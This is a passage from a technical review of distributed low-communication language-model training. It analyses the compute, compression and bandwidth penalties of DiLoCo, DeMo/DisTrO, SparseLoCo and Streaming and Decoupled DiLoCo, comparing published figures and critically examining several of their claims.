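Charles and colleagues also tested models that trained on 4 and 16 times the usual amount of text. With up to four replicas, the methods compared much as before, although the researchers did not adjust any settings for the longer runs. They found that the best outer learning rate depends on M and H but hardly at all on model size once a model has a few hundred million parameters, so developers can choose it using small runs.

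### Longer intervals

Under the rule of thumb given earlier, sites training a 10-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections need an interval of roughly 80 to 200 steps, which is longer than H = 30. Charles and colleagues tested intervals of 1, 5, 10, 30, 100 and 300 steps. The loss rose with the interval from H = 5 onwards, but less steeply for larger models, so large models can probably be trained with longer intervals between exchanges.

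H = 1 gave the worst results, even though the replicas synchronise after every step. DiLoCo with H = 1 differs from ordinary training because each replica applies AdamW before the averaging, and the outer optimiser then adds its own momentum.

Horoi and colleagues give exact figures for one small model with 178 million parameters, trained with eight replicas. They tuned the settings separately for each synchronisation interval. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.881.

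| H | Loss | Extra compute compared with H = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.950 | – |
| 60 | 2.957 | 5% |
| 120 | 2.976 | 20% |
| 240 | 3.008 | 50% |

At this size, an eightfold reduction in exchanges requires 50% more compute, on top of the penalty for H = 30. A model of several billion parameters should lose less, but an estimate for a run with H = 200 should still allow for a larger penalty than the one measured at H = 30.

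In the original experiments, lengthening the interval between synchronisations from H = 50 to H = 1,000 steps raised perplexity by 2.9%, which Douillard and colleagues describe as very mild. But recovering that 2.9% would take roughly 80% more training, based on how much extra steps improved ordinary training in the same study. The figure is high partly because a small model that has already seen so much text learns little from more of it.

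### Extrapolating to thousands of replicas

Some proposals for dispersed training involve hundreds or thousands of sites. To estimate the penalty there, one can start from the joint scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their DiLoCo runs up to 2.4 billion parameters:

$$L = 19.226\,N^{-0.0985}M^{0.0116}$$

More replicas raise the loss and more parameters lower it. To keep the loss constant as M grows, N has to grow in proportion to M to the power of 0.0116/0.0985, or about 0.118. With 20 tokens per parameter, compute rises with the square of N, so

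$$C \propto M^{\,2 \times 0.0116/0.0985} \approx M^{0.24}$$

Compared with a single replica, this gives 1.6 times the compute for eight replicas, 3 times for 100 and about 9 times for 10,000.

Epoch AI made a similar estimate from the same study. It estimates that going from one replica to eight multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, and suggests that 10,000 replicas would "naively" need 6 times the compute of centralised training. The second figure follows from the first if every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies compute by another 1.5, since 10,000 is 8 to the power of 4.43 and 1.5 to the power of 4.43 is about 6. The two estimates differ by less than a tenth at eight replicas, but by almost half at 10,000.

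Both estimates extrapolate a line fitted to M = 1 to 8 across three more orders of magnitude. The joint law is also inaccurate within the range it was fitted to, because it gives the same percentage gap for models of every size. It predicts that eight replicas have a 2.4% higher loss than one, but the measured difference was 4.0% at 35 million parameters and 1.5% at 2.4 billion.

Charles and colleagues also fitted a separate law for each number of replicas, which allows the gap to change with model size:

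| Method | Fitted loss | Size at which it matches ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 18.129 N^−0.0953 | – |
| 4 replicas | 19.762 N^−0.0992 | about 4 billion parameters |
| 8 replicas | 21.051 N^−0.1018 | about 10 billion parameters |

The loss falls slightly faster with model size when there are more replicas, so each DiLoCo line eventually crosses the line for ordinary training. Taken at face value, the lines imply that the penalty vanishes near 4 billion parameters for four replicas and near 10 billion for eight.

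The larger runs contradict the scaling laws' prediction for DiLoCo with four replicas. At 4 billion parameters, its loss should have equalled that of ordinary training but was 0.27% higher. At 10 billion, it should have been about 0.4% lower but was 0.29% higher. These misses are small compared with the laws' 3.5% error for ordinary training at 10 billion parameters, but an error that large also makes the laws too imprecise to locate the model size at which the two losses cross. The exponents for ordinary training and four replicas differ by only 0.0039, and rounding in the last printed digit could put the crossing anywhere from about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

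The separate scaling laws become hard to believe at larger model sizes. Above about 26 billion parameters, they predict that eight replicas will outperform a single replica with the same outer optimiser, but nothing about how averaging works explains why splitting the batch should help. A developer planning a large run across a few sites would do better to assume a small penalty than none.

### Measurements with up to 128 replicas

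Until recently, the largest comparisons at equal compute used 16 to 20 replicas. Horoi and colleagues tested up to 128 replicas on a 178-million-parameter model and up to 64 on a 512-million-parameter model, with H = 30 and the total amount of text held constant. The next table shows their losses, converted into compute relative to a single replica, beside the two extrapolations.

| Replicas | Joint law | Epoch AI's rate | Measured, 178 million parameters | Measured, 512 million parameters |
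|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| 64 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| 128 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 24 | not run |
| 10,000 | 9 | 6 | not run | not run |

The extrapolations are about right at eight replicas and far too low beyond that. Under the joint law, each doubling of the number of replicas raises the loss by 0.8%. In the smaller model, the measured increase was 0.5% from one replica to two, 1.9% from eight to 16, and 5.0% from 64 to 128. Because the increase per doubling grows, no single power of the number of replicas can describe it. With 128 replicas, the model with 178 million parameters was about as good as an ordinarily trained model with 36 million.

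Other experiments also found higher loss with more replicas. *LACCO* (2026) reports that the loss of a 134-million-parameter model rose by 6.9%, from 2.941 with two DiLoCo replicas to 3.143 with 16. Horoi and colleagues found a 4.3% increase over the same range, but they adjusted other settings as they added replicas and *LACCO* did not, which may explain much of the difference. Belilovsky and colleagues found that training a 512-million-parameter model on 96 replicas with AdamW raised its loss by 12% over ordinary training, a gap equivalent to about ten times the compute. That team overlaps with the team behind the 128-replica study and used the same data and model sizes, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

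It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to large models. With 64 replicas, each copy of the 178-million-parameter model processed only four passages of text per step. A large run processes far more text per step, so each replica would have a less noisy gradient. The penalty at 64 replicas fell from 8.9 to 5.6 when the model grew to 512 million parameters, but the total batch also grew fourfold, so it is unclear which change helped. A larger batch only partly helps. In the fits by Charles and colleagues, the best total batch grows as the number of replicas to the power of 0.34, so going from one replica to 100 makes it about five times larger and leaves each replica with about a twentieth of the original batch.

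The factors of 6 and 9 at 10,000 replicas are probably too low for small models trained with standard DiLoCo, and nobody has tested them on large ones. A project with hundreds of sites has good reason to group neighbouring sites and have each group train one replica, if the links within each group are fast enough.

### Changing the exchange or the optimiser

Researchers have tried to improve both the way replicas exchange updates and the optimisers they use. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* changes the exchange by using a gossip method, in which each machine mixes its parameters with those of a few others instead of averaging across all machines, so the replicas agree only approximately. Some of the mixing happens during training, and the replicas wait for the rest, which brings them closer together. On models of up to a billion parameters, the method learned about as well as DiLoCo but not better,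 so the learning penalty remains roughly the same. Its gains are shorter waits and better tolerance of failures.

New optimisers reduce the learning penalty. MuLoCo, which Thérien and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces AdamW with Muon inside each replica. A model stores most of its parameters in large matrices, and an update to a matrix is usually much stronger in a few directions than in the rest. Muon gives all directions about the same strength. IsoLoCo, which Horoi and colleagues propose, does something similar to the averaged update once per round, which takes far less calculation than doing it at every step.

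A test by Horoi and colleagues shows why this helps. With eight replicas, DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.950 and IsoLoCo reached 2.889. Weakening only the strongest directions gave 2.894, almost the full gain, while strengthening only the weak directions gave 2.931. So most of the avoidable damage comes from a few directions that dominate the average. With 128 replicas, IsoLoCo's loss was 9.7% above that of ordinary AdamW training, compared with 16.5% for DiLoCo.

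Some of the penalty also comes from β₂, an AdamW setting that most earlier studies left unchanged. It determines how many recent steps AdamW uses to estimate the typical size of a gradient. A replica with a small batch has noisier gradients and should average over more steps. Belilovsky and colleagues made that change in a run with 512 million parameters and 64 replicas, and the loss fell from 2.884 to 2.849, which is worth about a quarter of the compute. But their main comparison lists a loss of 2.881 for what appears to be the same arrangement, so their AdamW figures may overstate the penalty by a similar amount.

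They then compared AdamW and Muon with two less common optimisers, SOAP and SPlus, which keep a running estimate of how the gradients of different parameters vary together and use it to spread the noise more evenly over all directions. These are the results for 96 replicas and 512 million parameters, with compute again estimated from the curve for ordinary AdamW training:

| Optimiser | Loss in ordinary training | Loss with 96 replicas | Compute penalty against the same optimiser | Compute penalty against the best optimiser |
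|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.958 | 10 | 20 |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.787 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.676 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.663 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Changing the optimiser cuts the penalty from about 10 to between 1.5 and 2.5. Belilovsky and colleagues compare each optimiser with its own result in ordinary training, which is the right way to study how averaging affects it. The last column is more relevant to the cost multiplier because its baseline is the best colocated run, which uses SOAP. Against that baseline, training with 96 replicas takes at least 2.2 times as much compute.

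With eight replicas, SOAP's penalty in the same comparison is about 14%, compared with 42% for AdamW against its own baseline. No published run has combined these optimisers with dozens of replicas and a model of several billion parameters. SOAP and SPlus also need more memory than Muon. A large site can spread the extra memory over many chips, but a small site may not have enough.

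## What is lost when updates are compressed

DiLoCo makes exchanges less frequent, but each one still includes a number for every parameter, which comes to 145 gigabytes for a model with 72.7 billion parameters at 16 bits per number. Compression shrinks each message, but it can add to the learning penalty because the replicas update the model with incomplete information. In controlled tests on small models, the best compressed method did almost as well as ordinary training when sites exchanged updates every 15 steps. At longer intervals, strong compression led to a substantial learning penalty.

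### Ways to send less

Quantisation uses fewer bits per number. With 2 bits, a replica sorts its numbers into four bins and sends only each number's bin, plus a short table with a typical value for each bin.

Sparsification sends only some of the numbers in an update and treats the rest as zero. The usual rule, called top-k, keeps the k largest. The replica also has to send their positions so that the receiver can put them in the right places. The choice of numbers strongly affects the final loss. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) sent about 3% of the numbers in each update of a 512-million-parameter model. The final loss was 2.70 with the largest numbers and 2.98 with random ones.

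DeMo sends only the largest components of each replica's momentum, the running average of its gradients. Components that build up more slowly stay on the replica until they are large enough to send.

All three approaches work much better with error feedback, which stores whatever a replica did not send and adds it to the next update. Suppose a replica can send one number per round, and parameter A should change by 1.0 each round and parameter B by 0.4. Without error feedback, the replica always sends A, and B never changes. With it, B's unsent change grows to 0.4, 0.8 and then 1.2, so the replica sends all of it in the third round and A's two accumulated changes in the fourth. In practice, replicas usually shrink the stored remainder a little each round, so very old changes count for less.

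### DeMo and DisTrO

Peng and colleagues describe one training step of DeMo as follows.

1. Each replica computes a gradient on its own text and adds it to its own momentum, without contacting the others.
2. It divides the momentum of each parameter matrix into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers.
3. It applies a discrete cosine transform to each block, which rewrites the 4,096 numbers as the strengths of 4,096 wave patterns. JPEG image compression uses the same transform.
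4. It selects the k strongest patterns in each block, with k between 1 and 32 in the main experiments.
5. It subtracts these patterns from its momentum. The remainder stays there, so the momentum doubles as the store for error feedback and needs no extra memory.
6. The replicas exchange the selected patterns, average them and reverse the transform.
7. Every replica moves each parameter by a fixed amount in the direction of the result's sign. All replicas make the same change, so they stay identical.

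The transform helps because each wave pattern affects all the parameters in its block, whereas ordinary top-k would change only a few of them. When Peng and colleagues left out the subtraction, the replicas kept selecting the same patterns and training went badly. Subtracting only a fifth of what was sent worked better than subtracting all of it.

DeMo belongs to a wider family of methods called DisTrO. Nous Research announced DisTrO in August 2024 with a report that gave results but no algorithm, and published DeMo three months later. The company's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* calls DeMo the "seed algorithm" of DisTrO. Psyche is its network for training on machines that different people contribute. According to the company's *Democratizing AI*, the Psyche version also lets a machine start its next step before it has downloaded all the updates from the last one. LambdaClass' *Lambda's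 new strategic partnership with Nous Research* adds that DisTrO sends only the sign of each pattern, which cuts the data by roughly another factor of three.

### Measured and announced reductions

The claimed savings run from about 20 to 10,000 times, but the largest figures have no published data behind them.

| Claimed reduction | Where it comes from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 702 times | DeMo, 1.2 billion parameters, 64 chips | Measured over 100 billion tokens |
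| 857 times | DisTrO, 1.2 billion parameters, 32 chips | Measured over 105 billion tokens |
| 1,000 to 3,000 times in pre-training | DisTrO report | "Preliminary tests", no data |
| Up to 10,000 times in fine-tuning | DisTrO report | Stated without data |
| 1,000 to 10,000 times in every training step | Psyche announcement | Stated without data |

The DisTrO report applied the factor of 10,000 only to fine-tuning and other training after the main run. VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model using machines* later applied it to the main run, giving "up to 10,000X during pre-training". The DisTrO report's abstract claims four to five orders of magnitude, although its only measured result is slightly less than three orders of magnitude.

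That result also depends on an unusual baseline. *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that each chip receives 74.4 gigabytes per step in ordinary training and 86.8 megabytes with DisTrO. The first figure equals 31 complete gradients of 2.4 gigabytes, one from each of the other chips. But a standard all-reduce combines the gradients along the way, so each chip receives only about 4.7 gigabytes, which is about 54 times what it receives with DisTrO. If a server distributes copies of each chip's compressed update, each chip sends only 2.8 megabytes, about 1,700 times less than with all-reduce.

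The gap between upload and download affects all top-k methods. Each replica selects different entries, so adding the messages together along the way would make them denser at each step. Each replica usually collects all the others' messages instead, so its download grows with the number of replicas. For this reason, Peng and colleagues recommend DeMo mainly for a small number of datacentres, each acting as one large replica.

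DisTrO reached a loss of 2.373, compared with 2.449 for ordinary training with AdamW. By the conversion used for DiLoCo, that improvement would be equivalent to nearly twice the compute, which is surprising for a method that leaves out most of the information. Both runs used the same AdamW settings, and a better-tuned baseline might have closed the gap. The DisTrO run also took 19.8 hours instead of 17.1 on the same number of chips, so it needed 16% more chip-hours for the same number of tokens. Nous Research now says compression and decompression take less than 1% of training time.

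The DeMo experiments show how much tuning can matter. In the long runs, even DeMo with k = 2 trained better than AdamW, but AdamW used a recommended learning rate because a full search would have taken too much compute. Peng and colleagues then trained a 300-million-parameter model on less text and searched eight learning rates and five values of β₂ for AdamW. This time, DeMo did worse than AdamW after the same number of updates. The paper's conclusion still describes "no noticeable slowdown in convergence".

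### SparseLoCo and a count of bits

SparseLoCo, which Sarfi and colleagues developed at the company Covenant AI, combines compression with DiLoCo's rare exchanges. As in DiLoCo, each replica m computes its difference Δₘ after H steps. It also keeps a store eₘ of what it has not yet sent. The rest of the round is

$$
\begin{aligned}
a_m &= \beta e_m + \Delta_m \\
\hat{\Delta}_m &= Q(\text{Top-}k(a_m)) \\
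e_m &\leftarrow a_m - \hat{\Delta}_m \\
\theta &\leftarrow \theta - \frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat{\Delta}_m
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line multiplies the stored remainder by β = 0.95, which shrinks it by 5% each round, and adds it to the new difference. In the second line, top-k selects the largest entries and Q quantises them. The third line stores the entries that the replica left out and the rounding errors in those it sent. The last line averages the messages from all M replicas and updates the shared model with an outer learning rate α.

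These equations omit DiLoCo's outer momentum because the store of unsent changes does a similar job. In one test, removing the outer momentum from DiLoCo raised the loss from 2.760 to 2.868. When each replica instead kept its own outer momentum and deleted the largest 25% of the momentum's entries after every round, the loss was 2.761. Top-k and outer momentum work badly together at high compression. Sarfi and colleagues suspect this is because the momentum keeps repeating the few large entries that are sent.

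The size of a message follows from the settings. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. They divided each matrix into blocks of 4,096 entries and kept the largest 64 in each. Every entry needs 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, since 2¹² = 4,096. That gives

$$\frac{64 \times (2+12)}{4096} = 0.21875 \text{ bits per parameter},$$

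or 146 times less than 32-bit updates and 73 times less than 16-bit ones. For 72.7 billion parameters, the message is about 2 gigabytes.

Positions take up six-sevenths of this message. In theory, about 7.4 bits per position would be enough, which would shrink the message by a third. Lidin and colleagues found that encodings close to this limit slowed the system down too much, but Sarfi and colleagues later came within about half a bit of it at similar settings, with negligible delay. DeMo's encoding is wasteful by comparison, since its published traffic with k = 32 works out to about 12 bytes per entry sent, almost seven times SparseLoCo's 14 bits.

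The download is again much larger than the upload. With 20 replicas, each must download 19 messages, or about 38 gigabytes, per exchange. A 16-bit all-reduce would require about 276 gigabytes, roughly seven times as much. These sizes are inconsistent with the reported exchange time. Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds per exchange on links limited to 110 megabits a second for upload and 500 for download. At those speeds, the upload would take about 145 seconds and the download about ten minutes. Either the links were faster or the messages were smaller than reported.

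### Controlled comparisons

Sarfi and colleagues used each method to train a 512-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens with eight replicas. The table converts their losses into compute with the same power law as before. The traffic column counts one message per replica at each exchange.

| Method | Entries sent | Total traffic per replica | Loss | Compute relative to AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
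| AdamW, every step | 100% | 2,500 GB | 2.69 | 1 |
| DiLoCo, H = 15 | 100% | 84 GB | 2.76 | 1.7 |
| DeMo, every step | 0.78% | 24 GB | 2.83 | 2.9 |
| DeMo, every step | 3.12% | 98 GB | 2.86 | 3.6 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 0.78% | 0.9 GB | 2.79 | 2.2 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 3.12% | 2.8 GB | 2.70 | 1.1 |

SparseLoCo's best setting needs about 8% more compute than ordinary training and sends almost 900 times less data. The 8% figure is uncertain because it comes from a gap of 0.01 between losses reported to two decimal places. The larger penalties may be too low, because the team's AdamW runs at 178 and 512 million parameters imply a flatter curve than the power law. Using that flatter curve would raise DiLoCo's factor to about 2.0 and DeMo's better factor to about 3.9.

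The two teams disagree about DeMo. Sarfi and colleagues found it clearly worse than DiLoCo, while Peng and colleagues, who also used eight replicas, found it better than DiLoCo at a similar reduction in data received. In Sarfi and colleagues' later test, DeMo also got worse when it sent more data, whereas in its original experiments it got better. Each team's own method came out ahead, and each team had more reason to tune its own method well. DiLoCo may have had poor settings in the later test too. Its loss was 2.6% above ordinary training, whereas Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 1.7% at a similar model size with twice the interval between synchronizations. SparseLoCo's lead over DiLoCo is therefore less certain than its closeness to AdamW.

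Sarfi and colleagues also tested the different kinds of compression separately. Quantising SparseLoCo's messages to 2 bits did no measurable harm, but 1 bit ruined the model, with a loss of 4.79. DisTrO can probably work with signs alone because DeMo uses only the sign of the averaged update anyway. The cosine transform improved DeMo's loss from 2.87 to 2.83 but worsened SparseLoCo's from 2.72 to 2.75, so its value depends on the rest of the method.

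SparseLoCo works best when it sends an intermediate share of the entries, and that share grows with the interval H between synchronizations. Sending very few entries delays too much information, while sending nearly all of them leaves little in the store of unsent values, which provides a benefit similar to momentum. With eight replicas, the best share was about 3% at H = 15 and 25% at H = 100. In a run with twice as much text and H = 250, it was 50%, the largest share tested.

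The savings from rare exchanges and from compression therefore do not simply multiply. At H = 15, sending 3.12% of the entries averages 0.21% per training step. At H = 100, sending 25% averages 0.25% per step, so the longer interval saves no traffic, and the loss rises from 2.70 to 2.82. A developer who wants only to reduce total traffic does better to exchange small messages fairly often.

### Compression and many replicas together

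Estimates of the cost multiplier often need a penalty for compression and another for the number of replicas. Sarfi and colleagues measured both together, with up to 32 replicas. These are the results for 512 million parameters, again as compute relative to AdamW:

| H | Replicas | DiLoCo | SparseLoCo, 1.56% of entries | SparseLoCo, best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 15 | 32 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
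| 50 | 8 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 32 | 6.0 | 9.9 | 4.2 |

Adding replicas still raises the compute needed when updates are compressed. Even at the best share of entries sent, going from eight replicas to 32 multiplies the compute by about 1.7 at H = 15 and 2.1 at H = 50. The compression penalty also varies with the interval, H. Compared with DiLoCo, sending 1.56% of the entries lowers the compute needed by 14 to 20% at H = 15 but raises it by 64 to 80% at H = 50. An estimate that multiplies separate penalties should therefore take its compression penalty from a test with a similar interval.

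The combined penalty was much smaller in the one larger model that Sarfi and colleagues tested. With 2 billion parameters, 16 replicas, H = 50 and 6.25% of the entries, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.36, against 2.34 for AdamW. That gap corresponds to about 20% more compute (9% to 31%, allowing for rounding). At 512 million parameters, the same settings corresponded to 2.7 times as much compute.

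Nobody has published a controlled test of both penalties with a larger model or with more than 32 replicas, so estimates for such runs still come from multiplying the two penalties together. Covenant-72B used up to 20 replicas, H = 30 and 1.56% of the entries, but Sarfi and colleagues considered a matching centralised run too expensive. At 512 million parameters with 16 replicas, sending the same share of entries multiplied the compute by 1.7 at H = 15 and by 5.6 at H = 50. The penalty for a 72-billion-parameter model is probably far below 5.6, because it had already fallen sharply by 2 billion parameters.

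## Hardware left idle by slow links and failures

A dispersed run can make as much progress per operation as a colocated run and still cost more, because its chips sit idle while data crosses the links between sites, slower sites catch up, or the system recovers from broken machines. With the original DiLoCo, slow links can leave chips idle for much of each round. Later versions keep training while sites exchange data, which removed almost all of the waiting for data in Google DeepMind's test across four regions of the United States.

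### Utilisation and the idle penalty

Utilisation is the share of time that chips spend computing:

$$u = \frac{T_{\text{compute}}}{T_{\text{compute}} + T_{\text{wait}}}$$

Compared with chips that never wait, the idle penalty is 1/u. At a utilisation of 80%, a run needs 1.25 times the chip-hours.

Suppose two sites train a 10-billion-parameter model over a link of 10 gigabits per second, with H = 100. Each step takes 0.8 seconds of computing, so a round contains 80 seconds of computing. The sites then stop and exchange 160 gigabits, which takes 16 seconds. Utilisation is 80/96, or 83%, and the idle penalty is 1.2.

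The same formula gives the bandwidth W that a developer needs for a chosen utilisation. If V is the size of the message and t the computing time per step, then

$$W = \frac{V}{Ht} \times \frac{u}{1-u}$$

The first factor is 2 gigabits a second in this example. The second is 1 at a utilisation of 50%, 4 at 80%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. The second factor grows so fast because raising utilisation means shortening a wait that is already short. Going from 95% to 99% requires cutting the wait to about a fifth, which takes about five times the bandwidth but saves only 4% of the chip-hours.

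Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth that a 10-billion-parameter model needs at five levels of utilisation. The figures are in gigabits a second.

| Method | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 105 | 184 | 222 | 222 | 391 |
| DiLoCo, H = 10 | 16 | 49 | 87 | 153 | 222 |
| DiLoCo, H = 50 | 3.0 | 11 | 23 | 41 | 127 |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 1.4 | 6.2 | 13 | 23 | 87 |
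| DiLoCo, H = 300 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 9.1 | 41 |
| Idle penalty | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

For H = 100, the formula gives 2 gigabits a second for 50% and 38 for 95%. The simulated figures are lower, partly because the simulator treats each layer of the model separately, so a site can send some layers while it is still computing others. The simulated figures are also coarse. The same few values recur throughout the published results, each about 21% above the one before, so the simulation evidently covered only those bandwidths. That is why ordinary training appears to need 222 gigabits a second for both 90% and 95%.

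With H = 100, DiLoCo needs 75 times less bandwidth than ordinary training to reach 50% utilisation, but only about ten times less to reach 95% and 4.5 times less to reach 99%. Ordinary training can overlap part of every exchange with that step's computing, but DiLoCo sends its data in a single large burst with little computing to overlap. A developer with a slow link therefore has to accept some idle time or lengthen the interval between exchanges, and a longer interval adds to the learning penalty.

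Larger models do not need proportionally faster links, because each step also takes longer. For a Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters, Charles and colleagues assume that each step takes 26 seconds. At H = 100, 95% utilisation then requires 34 gigabits a second, compared with 23 for the smaller model. DeepSeek v3 needs 72 because it uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, which shortens the computing, but the sites still have to exchange all of them.

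### Bandwidth and latency

Distance adds latency, a delay before the first data arrive that more bandwidth does not shorten. Charles and colleagues estimate the time for one exchange as the all-reduce traffic divided by the bandwidth, plus the latency. Of these, only the traffic grows with the model. Their slowest example network has a bandwidth of 10 gigabits a second and a latency of 0.01 seconds. In the two-site example, the data take 16 seconds to cross a link like that, so latency adds less than a tenth of a percent to the transfer time.

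Distance adds little time to each round, even when sites are on opposite sides of the world. Light takes about 0.1 seconds to travel 20,000 kilometres through fibre, about 0.1% of a 96-second round. Some exchange procedures pass data around a ring of sites, which takes 14 successive transfers with eight sites. Even if each transfer were delayed by 0.1 seconds, this would add only 1.4 seconds per round.

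Latency becomes a serious problem when sites exchange data at every step. With 0.8-second steps and unlimited bandwidth, one 0.1-second delay per step lowers utilisation to 89%, and 14 such delays lower it to 36%. Adding fibre doesn't help, because the signal travels no faster. Systems that split a model's layers between distant machines have the same problem. DiLoCo is limited almost entirely by bandwidth rather than latency.

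### Streaming DiLoCo

A site that keeps computing while it sends data does not have to wait if the data arrive in time. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) made this possible with three changes to DiLoCo.

They first divided the model into fragments of three layers each and gave every fragment its own schedule. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, the sites exchange one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, so total traffic stays the same, but the largest burst shrinks, by a factor of eight for a model with 24 layers.

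The second change lets training continue during the exchange. A site sends its fragment, takes a few more steps and then receives the combined update. Its own copy has changed by then, so it merges the two, in most tests with a simple average. The third change reduces each number in the message to 4 bits, but the receiver adds them at full precision.

The simulator shows what each change contributes. These are the bandwidths, in gigabits a second, for 10 billion parameters and H = 100:

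| Method | 50% utilisation | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DiLoCo | 1.7 | 34 | 105 |
| With fragments | 1.7 | 13 | 19 |
| With fragments, training during the exchange | 1.7 | 6.2 | 7.5 |
| With all three changes | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Once the exchange overlaps with training, gaining the last few percent of utilisation takes little extra bandwidth. Going from 95% to 99% takes three times the bandwidth with the original method but only about a fifth more with all three changes. The first row should match the H = 100 row in the previous table, since both studies give the same model size, interval and step time, but its values are 20 to 45% higher. The simulations are therefore good for comparing methods but less reliable for choosing a link.

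Douillard and colleagues also trained real models, mostly with two replicas. At 1 billion parameters and 25 billion tokens, all three changes together gave a loss of 2.66, compared with 2.67 for ordinary training. With 250 billion tokens, both methods reached 2.45. They estimated that the shorter run would take 0.67 hours with unlimited bandwidth and 0.88 hours at 1 gigabit a second, a utilisation of 76% and an idle penalty of 1.31. Ordinary training would take 109 hours over that link. The penalty is fairly high because a model this small takes only about 0.1 seconds per step, which leaves little time for data to arrive.

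Training while updates are being exchanged slightly harms learning, because the combined update is out of date when it arrives. In tests on a model with 500 million parameters, the loss rose by less than 0.2% when updates arrived up to ten steps late. By the conversion used for the learning penalty, that is equivalent to wasting up to 4% of the compute. Douillard and colleagues recommend an overlap of at most five steps, since a longer one hardly improves utilisation. They also tested letting one of two sites receive its updates later than the other. Training still worked well with a delay of up to five steps, which suggests that sites can run at slightly different speeds.

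DiLoCo also uses two-thirds more memory than ordinary training, because each site stores a copy of the shared model and the outer optimiser's momentum. If the model is split into fragments, a site can keep most of this data in ordinary computer memory and load only the fragment it needs onto the training chips. For a model with 100 billion parameters, this reduces the extra memory needed on the chips to about 2%.

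### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo still needs every site to take part in each exchange, so if one site breaks down, the others soon have to stop. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research published in April 2026, describes a method that removes this requirement.

The team divides the chips into groups called learners. Each learner trains its own replica of the model, and one site can have several learners. A central program, the syncer, combines their work. It runs on ordinary processors, which the team considers more stable than training chips.

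1. Each learner trains on its own data without stopping. After every step it tells the syncer how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, K, have reported. Most of the experiments use K = 1.
3. If there is time to spare before the learners need the result, the syncer waits a little longer so that more of them can take part. The team calls this the grace window.
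4. The syncer fetches the fragment from the learners that have reported, combines their changes and applies the outer optimiser.
5. It sends the new fragment to all learners, and each one replaces its own copy when the fragment arrives.

The team used 24 fragments and H = 24, so the syncer handles one fragment per step, and each exchange has two steps to finish.

In the fourth step, the syncer weights each learner by its number of tokens multiplied by its tokens per step. Suppose one learner has taken 24 steps of 1 million tokens. A slower learner that has taken 12 steps of the same size gets half the weight. A learner that has lost half its chips and taken 24 steps of half a million tokens gets a quarter, because its smaller batches give noisier updates.

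The method of averaging also matters. Updates from different learners point in almost unrelated directions, so their plain average gets shorter as the number of learners grows. For most of the model, the team instead averages the updates' lengths and directions separately. With 16 learners, this raised the average text score of a 2-billion-parameter model from 52.7 to 54.5.

A learner that stops only briefly resumes with slightly outdated parameters and catches up as new fragments arrive. After a longer failure, it copies the parameters and optimiser state from a healthy learner, which keeps training while it sends them. The recovering learner stores the fragments that arrive during the copy and applies them afterwards. Ordinary training has to pause while a returning group receives such a copy, which is three times the size of the model.

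The quorum and grace window also let the team mix chips of different ages. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model with eight learners, four on each of two generations of Google's TPU chips. The slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest, and the team added another 10% of variation in speed. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84% of the time, an idle penalty of 1.19. With a quorum of one (K = 1) and no grace window, useful time rose to 100%, but the syncer often used the work of only one learner, and the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window kept useful time at 100% and raised the score to 37.0.

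Learners can also join partway through a run. The team started another experiment with four learners and added more from time to time, as a developer might with chips that are free at night. The total compute stayed the same, and half of it was used while the extra learners were available. Doubling the number of learners during those periods cut the training time to 0.75 of the original, and quadrupling it cut the time to 0.62, as expected if adding learners caused no delay. Ordinary training gained nothing from doubling, because its pauses and slower exchanges used up the time saved. With four times the learners, Decoupled DiLoCo's loss rose by 0.23%, about as much as it would with 5% less compute.

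### Simulated results and real runs

The most widely quoted figures for Decoupled DiLoCo come from a summary that Douillard wrote for Google DeepMind. It compares the method with ordinary training on three measures:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth between eight datacentres | 198 Gbit/s | 0.84 Gbit/s | Simulation |
| Useful time under heavy failures | 27% | 88% | Simulation |
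| Average benchmark accuracy | 64.4% | 64.1% | Trained models |

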